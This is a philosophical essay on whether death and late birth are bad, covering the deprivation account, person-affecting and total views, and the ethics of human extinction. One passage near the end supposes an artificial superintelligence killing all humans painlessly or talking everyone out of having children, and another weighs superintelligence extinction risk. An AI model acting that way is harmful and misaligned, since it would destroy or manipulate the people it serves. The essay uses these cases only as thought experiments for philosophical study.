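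Warren's reading makes the argument more secure but less ambitious. On this reading, Lucretius offers a second reason to believe what Epicurus had argued on other grounds, that there is nothing bad about the condition of being dead. Nagel already agrees with that. To show that people should not fear death *now*, an Epicurean still needs the principle from the Letter to Menoeceus that what causes no distress when present is not worth fearing in advance.

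The modern version is a more serious threat to the deprivation account. In *How A-theoretic Deprivationists Should Respond to Lucretius*, Deng (2015) considers a life that runs from 1981 to 2046. If the person had not died in 2046, they would have lived until 2056. Their life would also have been ten years longer if it had begun in 1971 and still ended in 2046. If each extra year is worth +10, the person loses 100 by dying early and another 100 by being born late. Yet hardly anyone regards a late birth as a misfortune. So either the deprivation account is wrong about why death is bad, or people are wrong about birth, or the two differ in some way that this calculation doesn't capture.

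### Could anyone have been born earlier?

Nagel argued that death deprives a person of time in a way that not being born earlier does not. If a man had not died when he did, he would have gone on living, so his death deprives him of the time that follows. But he could not have been born more than a few weeks earlier, through premature labour, because anyone born much earlier would have been someone else. In Nagel's view, all of one person's possible lives share the same beginning and can diverge only after it.

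John Martin Fischer's counterexample is a fertilised egg that spends many years in a freezer. If the clinic had thawed it sooner, the person who grew from it would apparently have been born much earlier. Cyr notes that Nagel came to doubt his own reply. In a footnote added to the essay's 1979 reprint, Nagel suggested that the solution must lie in our different attitudes to the past and the future.

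Frederik Kaufman tried to defend Nagel's reply by distinguishing two senses of "person". A person in the "thin" sense is whatever a human being essentially is, such as a brain or a soul. A person in the "thick" sense is someone with particular memories, projects and character. If the clinic had thawed the egg decades earlier, the same organism might have existed, but it would have grown up among different people and become a different thick person. A later death, by contrast, would only extend the life of the thick person who already exists. Kaufman holds that thick persons are the ones we care about when we think about death.

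Cyr replies that we also care about losses that shape who a person becomes. A child who gets no decent education would have become a different thick person with a good education, but the lack of it is still bad for the child. Deng reports a similar objection from Johansson that a serious accident in infancy would have given you a very different psychology but would still have happened to you.

Frozen embryos give a simpler reason to doubt that people are untroubled by their late birth only because they could not have been born earlier. If that were the explanation, people who grew from long-frozen embryos should be troubled, since they lost years they could have had. But it would be strange for them to mourn the years their embryos were frozen as others mourn an early death.

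### The bias toward the future

Derek Parfit changed Nagel's mind with a thought experiment. Imagine waking up in hospital with no memory of the previous day. A nurse says that you have either already had a long and very painful operation, or are about to have a shorter and less painful one that you will then forget. Most people would hope that the operation was over, although this means more pain in their lives as a whole. We seem to care much more about the future than about the past.

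Anthony Brueckner and Fischer turned this into a reply to the symmetry argument in 1986. Since death is not painful, they needed a case about pleasure. You are in hospital to test a drug that gives you an hour of intense pleasure and then makes you forget it, and you don't know whether you took it yesterday or will take it tomorrow. Most people would prefer to be taking it tomorrow. Brueckner and Fischer concluded that death deprives us of future pleasures, which we care about, while late birth deprives us only of past pleasures, which we don't care about.

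This doesn't affect Lucretius's own argument if Warren is right that Lucretius compares two periods without experience and doesn't discuss how we feel about them. We also aren't completely indifferent to past goods. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, most people who had to die tomorrow would rather have a thousand glorious years behind them than fifty.

Feldman (2011), in *Brueckner and Fischer On the Evil of Death*, argues that their principle has several possible meanings and does not solve the problem on any of them. It might mean that death is bad because it deprives people of *particular* pleasures they care about. But people rarely know which pleasures they will miss, and Luna had no interest in the poems she would have read. Or it might mean that death is bad because it deprives people of future pleasures *in general*, which they care about having. Death would then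 not be bad for a depressed teenager who has stopped caring about her future, even if she would soon have recovered.

Brueckner and Fischer later changed the principle to concern what it is *rational* to care about, which deals with the teenager case. Johansson found another problem. If the person in Deng's example had been born in 1971, it would have been rational for them in 1975 to care about the pleasures of 1976. Those pleasures would have made their life better in the usual way, whatever it is rational for the actual person to think about them now. Brueckner and Fischer reply that we should judge both lives from the present, when the pleasures of 1976 are in the past either way. Deng agrees with Johansson that this makes sense only if the value of a pleasure changes with time.

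Deng then tries to show that it might. According to *A-theories* of time, the present is special and the passage of time is a real change in the world. Deng proposes that A-theorists could also hold that pleasures and pains lose their value for people once they are past. We would then count only present and future experiences when judging whether an event is bad for someone. In Deng's example, a traveller's life is currently worth +100 if she dies on a flight and +1,000 if she survives, so dying would have a value of −900. An earlier birth would have added only experiences that are now past, so her late birth is not bad for her.

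One consequence is that whether these events are bad for a person changes over time. Before the person's birth, both the late birth and the early death are bad for them. Neither is bad for them once they would have died anyway. Schubert's death at 31 would therefore have stopped being bad for him long ago. Deng doesn't think this is such a bad result. Johansson objects that a man whose days are all equally pleasant does not become worse off each day just because he has fewer of them left. Deng replies that the man's current well-being stays the same and only the value of his remaining future falls.

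This reply avoids an absurdity but has trouble with past losses. Suppose a woman spends her twenties in a coma and then recovers completely. When she is forty, all the pleasures she missed would have been in the past, so on Deng's proposal the coma is no longer bad for her overall. But most people would say that losing her twenties is still one of the worst things that has happened to her. Because the proposal treats the coma like a late birth, it does not correctly explain how late birth differs from early death.

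### The price of symmetry

Since these replies all have serious difficulties, defenders of the deprivation account may do better to accept that late birth and early death can be equally bad for a person. Feldman suggested in 1991 that we could try to see late birth as bad instead of ceasing to see early death as bad. According to Johansson, this seems so odd because we usually have reason to prevent bad things, and nobody can prevent their own late birth, so we wrongly infer that it is not bad. Deng is not convinced, because we can at least wish that other unpreventable evils had not happened, and late birth does not seem to call even for that wish.

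Draper's distinction between what is comparatively bad and what is a genuine evil makes the position easier to accept. A late birth may be comparatively bad, in that an earlier one would have given the person a better life. But it doesn't frustrate hopes or break attachments, as an early death does. According to the encyclopedia, early death also cuts off plans, which people can only make for the future. Defenders of the deprivation account who accept the symmetry can no longer explain how bad death is by the amount of good life it takes away. They also need to explain why some losses matter more than others of the same size.

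The modern symmetry argument also raises a problem for Epicureans, because it relies on the common feeling that late birth is no misfortune, while Epicurus thought that common feelings about death were badly mistaken. His followers need to explain why we should trust people's calm about late birth rather than their distress about death. Otherwise, the symmetry could equally well show that late birth is worse than people suppose.

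## People who never exist and the extinction of humanity

If being born late can deprive a person of good years, people who are never born might seem to lose even more. Whether they lose anything matters for the ethics of having children and for whether human extinction would be bad. On a strict *person-affecting view*, one outcome is worse than another only if it is worse for someone. On an *impersonal view*, an outcome can be worse without being worse for anyone. The best-known impersonal view is the *total view*, which ranks outcomes by their total welfare, regardless of who has it.

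Suppose a couple decides not to have a child who would have been happy. The total view implies that, other things being equal, this outcome is worse than if they had the child. The strict person-affecting view implies that it isn't worse, unless the child who never exists counts as someone for whom it is worse.

### Death and never existing

Never existing seems similar to death in that, for both, we compare an outcome in which a person enjoys some period of life with one in which nobody is there to enjoy it. If the person's absence doesn't stop death from being a misfortune, it is not obvious why it should stop never existing from being a misfortune too.

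Nagel answers that only someone who has existed at some time and place can suffer a loss, even if the loss itself has no date. Beethoven may have regretted having no children, and the world may be poorer without them. But Nagel denies that never existing was a misfortune for the children themselves, and adds that this is relevant to whether contraception is akin to murder.

McMahan draws the line in the same place, because death always happens to an actual person, while never existing happens to nobody. The distinction isn't arbitrary. When Hilda dies at 25, we compare two lives that are both hers, one of 25 years and one of 55, and she is missing from one of the outcomes only after her death. For the children Beethoven never had, one of the outcomes contains no life to compare with the other.

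### Counting a missing life as zero

Feldman's formula, which compares what two possible worlds are worth to a person, can obscure this distinction. Beethoven might have had a daughter whose life would have been worth +500 to her. If a world without her is worth 0 to her, the formula implies that never existing is as bad for her as an early death that deprives someone else of 500. Every happy person whom anyone could have conceived but didn't would also be a victim.

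Some philosophers still have a good reason to assign a welfare level of zero to people who don't exist, because it helps explain why it would be bad for a child to come into existence if the child's life would be entirely miserable, as most people think. Carlson and Johansson (2017), in *Well-Being without Being?*, examine Neil Feit's version of this explanation. Feit holds that people have a welfare level of zero wherever they do not exist. If Nora has a life worth −300, to use an invented figure, she is 300 worse off than if she had never existed. To avoid treating Beethoven's daughter, who never existed, as a victim, Feit adds that only people who actually exist at some time can be harmed or benefited.

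Feit argues, much as Bradley does about the dead, that Nora has zero well-being in a world where she never exists because she feels neither pleasure nor pain there. Carlson and Johansson reply that feeling neither may amount to zero well-being only for people who exist, which is the point in dispute. Michael Jackson, who died in 2009, now has neither money nor debts, but it would be odd to conclude that he has zero wealth and is richer than some living Americans. Assigning Nora zero well-being also fits badly with theories on which pleasure is not the only good. If a person without friends or knowledge is badly off, Nora would seem to be badly off in a world where she never exists, which is absurd.

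The deprivation account judges a death by comparing two possible lives of the same person, so its defenders can say that the formula gives no value, not even zero, for a world in which the person never lives. The formula then doesn't apply to Beethoven's daughter. But it doesn't apply to Nora either, and on a strict person-affecting view, a world can't be worse for containing her unless it is worse for her than never existing.

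### Good for a person, but not better

McMahan thinks it would be wrong to create a miserable person because existence would be bad for that person. This explanation doesn't require assigning a well-being level of zero to someone who never exists. He also thinks that if existence can be bad for a person, it can be good for one. Accepting only that it can be bad would be arbitrary, and would create a presumption against having children, because every birth would risk harming the child and none could benefit the child.

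This is the first step in what McMahan calls the *reconciliation strategy*, a fallback he offers to Epicureans who still want to object to killing. If a child's life is worth living, there is someone for whom existence is good, namely the child. Likewise, someone who might have died five years ago but has had a good life since has benefited from those years and was alive to enjoy them. So the claim that living on is good for people is compatible with the existence requirement.

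An Epicurean can resist by appealing to the *Comparative View*, which Jan Narveson named and defended in 1978. Roughly, it says that something is good for a person only if the alternative would be worse for that person. The Epicurean can then argue:

1. Death is not bad for the person who dies, or worse for that person than living on.
2. If living on is good for a person, then death would be worse for that person (the Comparative View).
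3. So living on is not good for anyone.

McMahan notes that the Comparative View seems to have conflicting implications. While a man is alive, it seems clear that living on is good for him, so dying would have been worse. If he dies instead, Epicurus's conclusion means that death is not bad for him, so living on would not have been better. But McMahan concedes that an Epicurean can avoid the conflict by consistently denying that living on is ever good.

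His main objection is that nothing supports step 2. The Comparative View is plainly true when the person exists in both outcomes, as when someone does or doesn't have a headache, but McMahan sees no reason to extend it to cases in which the person exists in only one. He therefore keeps the claim that living on is good for people but gives up the claim that it is *better* for them than dying. On this view, death is bad because of the good it excludes. He calls this badness *quasi-impersonal* because death is bad for nobody, but its badness still depends on what would be good for a particular person.

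This account has a serious drawback. As McMahan says, it implies that death is bad in the same way that it is bad when someone whose life would have been worth living never comes into existence. Suppose a murderer kills a woman who had 40 good years left, and a couple decides against having a child who would have had 80. The couple's decision excludes twice as many good years as the murder, so by this measure it is worse.

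An Epicurean could reply that the woman had a right to her life. That right would explain why the murder is wrong, but not what she lost by it. The Epicurean could also give extra weight to goods that would go to people who already exist, but this is hard to justify for someone who thinks these people are no worse off without those goods.

The deprivation account explains the difference more simply: the woman lost 40 years and the child lost nothing. But anyone who also accepts the total view must still compare the woman's 40 years with the child's 80, because the total view counts the child's years whether or not anybody lost them.

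### Two ways for humanity to end

Two cases of extinction show most clearly how views about death combine with views about outcomes. In the first, everyone dies at the same moment, without pain or warning. In the second, everyone freely decides not to have children, and people live contented lives until the last of them dies of old age. The second case is idealised. In reality, the last generation would have no younger people to look after it, and Samuel Scheffler has argued that many things would lose their value for people who knew that humanity was about to end.

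Some rough figures give an idea of the scale. If 8 billion people die with an assumed average of 40 years left, they lose 320 billion life-years. The astronomer Carl Sagan estimated that 500 trillion people could still be born if humanity lasted another ten million years with a steady population and an average lifetime of 100 years. Those people would live for 50 quadrillion years in total, more than 150,000 times as many. If we also assume that the missing years would be good on the whole, the four combinations give these verdicts:

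| View of death | View of outcomes | Sudden painless death for everyone | Universal voluntary childlessness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epicurean | Strict person-affecting | Not bad | Not bad |
| Deprivation account | Strict person-affecting | Very bad: 8 billion people lose 320 billion life-years | Not bad |
| Epicurean | Impersonal total | Extremely bad: 320 billion plus 50 quadrillion life-years never happen, but nobody suffers a misfortune | Extremely bad: 50 quadrillion life-years never happen |
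| Deprivation account | Impersonal total | Extremely bad: the same total, including 320 billion life-years lost by the people who die | Extremely bad: 50 quadrillion life-years never happen |

The first row is the hardest to accept. An Epicurean can count the family's grief as part of what is bad about an ordinary murder, but if everyone dies at once, nobody is left to grieve. The Epicurean can still call it wrong to kill everyone, perhaps because it violates their rights, but must also accept that nothing bad has happened to anyone.

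The second row matches the common judgement that killing everyone is far worse than everyone freely deciding not to have children. But it gives extinction no special importance. Derek Parfit asked people to compare peace, a war that kills 99 per cent of humanity, and a war that kills everyone. He thought the difference between the two wars was much greater than the difference between peace and the first war. On the strict view, killing the last 1 per cent adds only 80 million deaths, or 3.2 billion life-years, to a loss of about 317 billion life-years.

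On the total view, Epicurus's argument does not affect how bad extinction is, only whether part of the badness is also a misfortune for the people who die. The view explains Parfit's judgement, but it also implies, awkwardly, that killing everyone would be only very slightly worse than universal childlessness, because the 320 billion life-years that people would lose in a sudden extinction are less than a thousandth of one per cent of the total. Henry Sidgwick, a nineteenth-century utilitarian, did call universal childlessness "the greatest of conceivable crimes".

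In practice, people don't seem to think about lives in this way. Johann Frick borrows John Broome's example of safer roads. The people whose lives are saved will have many descendants, whose combined welfare will usually be far greater than their own, yet nobody counts the descendants when deciding what a road scheme is worth. Beard and Kaczmarek (2019), in *On the Wrongness of Human Extinction*, suggest that we may leave them out because we know so little about their lives. They point out that we do count future people's welfare when a measure aims to improve it, as some genetic research does. This weakens Frick's argument but doesn't fully answer it, because we can have reason to improve the lives of people who will exist anyway without having reason to create more people.

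What philosophers who study extinction call *equivalence views* hold that extinction is bad only because of the suffering and early deaths that bring it about. *Further-loss views* add the loss of what would have come afterwards, which may include art and science as well as happy lives. If an artificial superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human being, killed everyone instantly and painlessly, people who hold an equivalence view would disagree about whether this was bad, depending on whether they agreed with Epicurus about death. If it instead persuaded everyone by good arguments not to have children, they would see nothing bad in the resulting extinction, while people who hold a further-loss view could still think it a disaster.

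Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, takes a person-affecting perspective and weighs the chance that superintelligence kills everyone now alive against the deaths from ageing and disease that it could prevent. If people have 40 years left on average and would have about 1,400 if all went well, building it now would raise their life expectancy as long as the risk of annihilation was below about 97 per cent. An Epicurean who also held a strict person-affecting view would have no reason to count the years lost or gained.

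### Who could object to extinction?

Finneron-Burns (2017), in *What's wrong with human extinction?*, asks when extinction would be wrong rather than how bad it would be. She relies on T. M. Scanlon's *contractualism*, the theory that an act is wrong if it would be forbidden by any set of principles that nobody could reasonably reject. Only individuals' own reasons count as grounds for rejection, so nobody can reject a principle merely because it leads to less welfare in the universe.

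She considers four reasons against extinction. It would prevent millions of people from being born, end rational life and civilisation, cause existing people pain or death, and cause various psychological traumas. She argues that a contractualist can accept only the last two. If we follow a principle that lets us leave someone uncreated, that person never exists and so bears no burden under it. She also thinks we can't neglect that person's interest in existing, because a person must exist to have interests.

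On this contractualist view, there is nothing wrong with humanity ending voluntarily and without distress. A sudden, painless end would be wrong if people have reason to object to death as well as to pain. An Epicurean contractualist could not object that being dead harms people, and would need another objection, such as that nobody had consented.

Beard and Kaczmarek reply that people have an interest in benefits as well as in avoiding burdens. Like McMahan, they hold that existence can be good for people without being better for them than never existing. They take this idea from a late paper by Parfit, who proposed a *wide person-affecting principle*. It says that an outcome is in one way worse than another if it benefits people less, even if the two outcomes contain different people. By this principle, a world without future generations is in one way worse, because existing would have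 been good for them.

They also doubt that existence is too basic to be good or bad for anyone. A life of misery is clearly against the interests of the person who lives it, so people's interests in the kind of life they would have can bear on whether we create them.

Finneron-Burns raises another worry. If possible people could object to not being created, they could object to almost anything we do, since most choices affect who is born. Beard and Kaczmarek answer that claims to be created differ in kind from the claims of existing people and can carry less weight. A contractualist could put existing people's needs first and still count the loss of future generations against extinction.

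This is a good answer to the worry about weight, but Beard and Kaczmarek go wrong in saying that failing to create happy people is also bad for them and a kind of harm. If existence can be good for people without being better for them, then never existing need not be bad for them, and McMahan's strategy depends on distinguishing these claims. Without the claim about harm, Beard and Kaczmarek have shown that there may be a reason to create happy people, but not that we wrong anybody if we don't. They acknowledge that their arguments would not force a contractualist to change their position.

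### An Epicurean case for indifference

Thomas Wells argues that even people alive today need not care whether humanity dies out. In *The Extinction of the Human Species Won't Matter*, he applies Epicurus's distinction between dying and being dead to the species. Disaster films show the horror of *becoming* extinct, and he thinks viewers confuse this with *being* extinct, which nobody will experience.

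Wells adds that there is even less reason to worry about a species than about a person. A species is only a category for grouping similar creatures, so it has no projects and no interest in its own survival. Humans might evolve into another species over millions of years, and he can't see why that should matter. He says people care about their children and their countries, but not about the species itself.

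He is probably right about the category, but that doesn't make extinction unimportant. Finneron-Burns, in *‘Humanity’*, distinguishes the species from what people value about it. She imagines a virus that destroys everyone's ability to reason. *Homo sapiens* would survive, but there would be no more science or art, and many people would say that humanity had ended. If our descendants kept these abilities but belonged to a different species, much of what people value would survive. Wells's example of gradual evolution is like this second case, so we can learn little from it about an extinction that leaves no successors.

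Wells also concedes that if there were no more humans, "those things we actually care about would necessarily also end". A woman who wants her grandchildren to flourish therefore has a reason to want humanity to survive at least as long as they do, whatever she thinks about biological categories.

His more Epicurean argument is that an empty universe would contain nobody to notice what was missing, and no perspective from which to compare it with one that contained people. Even if being extinct is bad for nobody, extinction could still matter unless a strict person-affecting view is true. Epicurus's argument is about what is bad for the person who dies, so it doesn't support that view.

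The point about perspective would also rule out too much. Finneron-Burns suggests that extinction might be a good thing if every future human being would live a wretched life. Nobody in an empty universe could notice that the suffering had stopped, but people alive now can compare the two futures and prefer the empty one. They can compare an empty future with a happy one in the same way.
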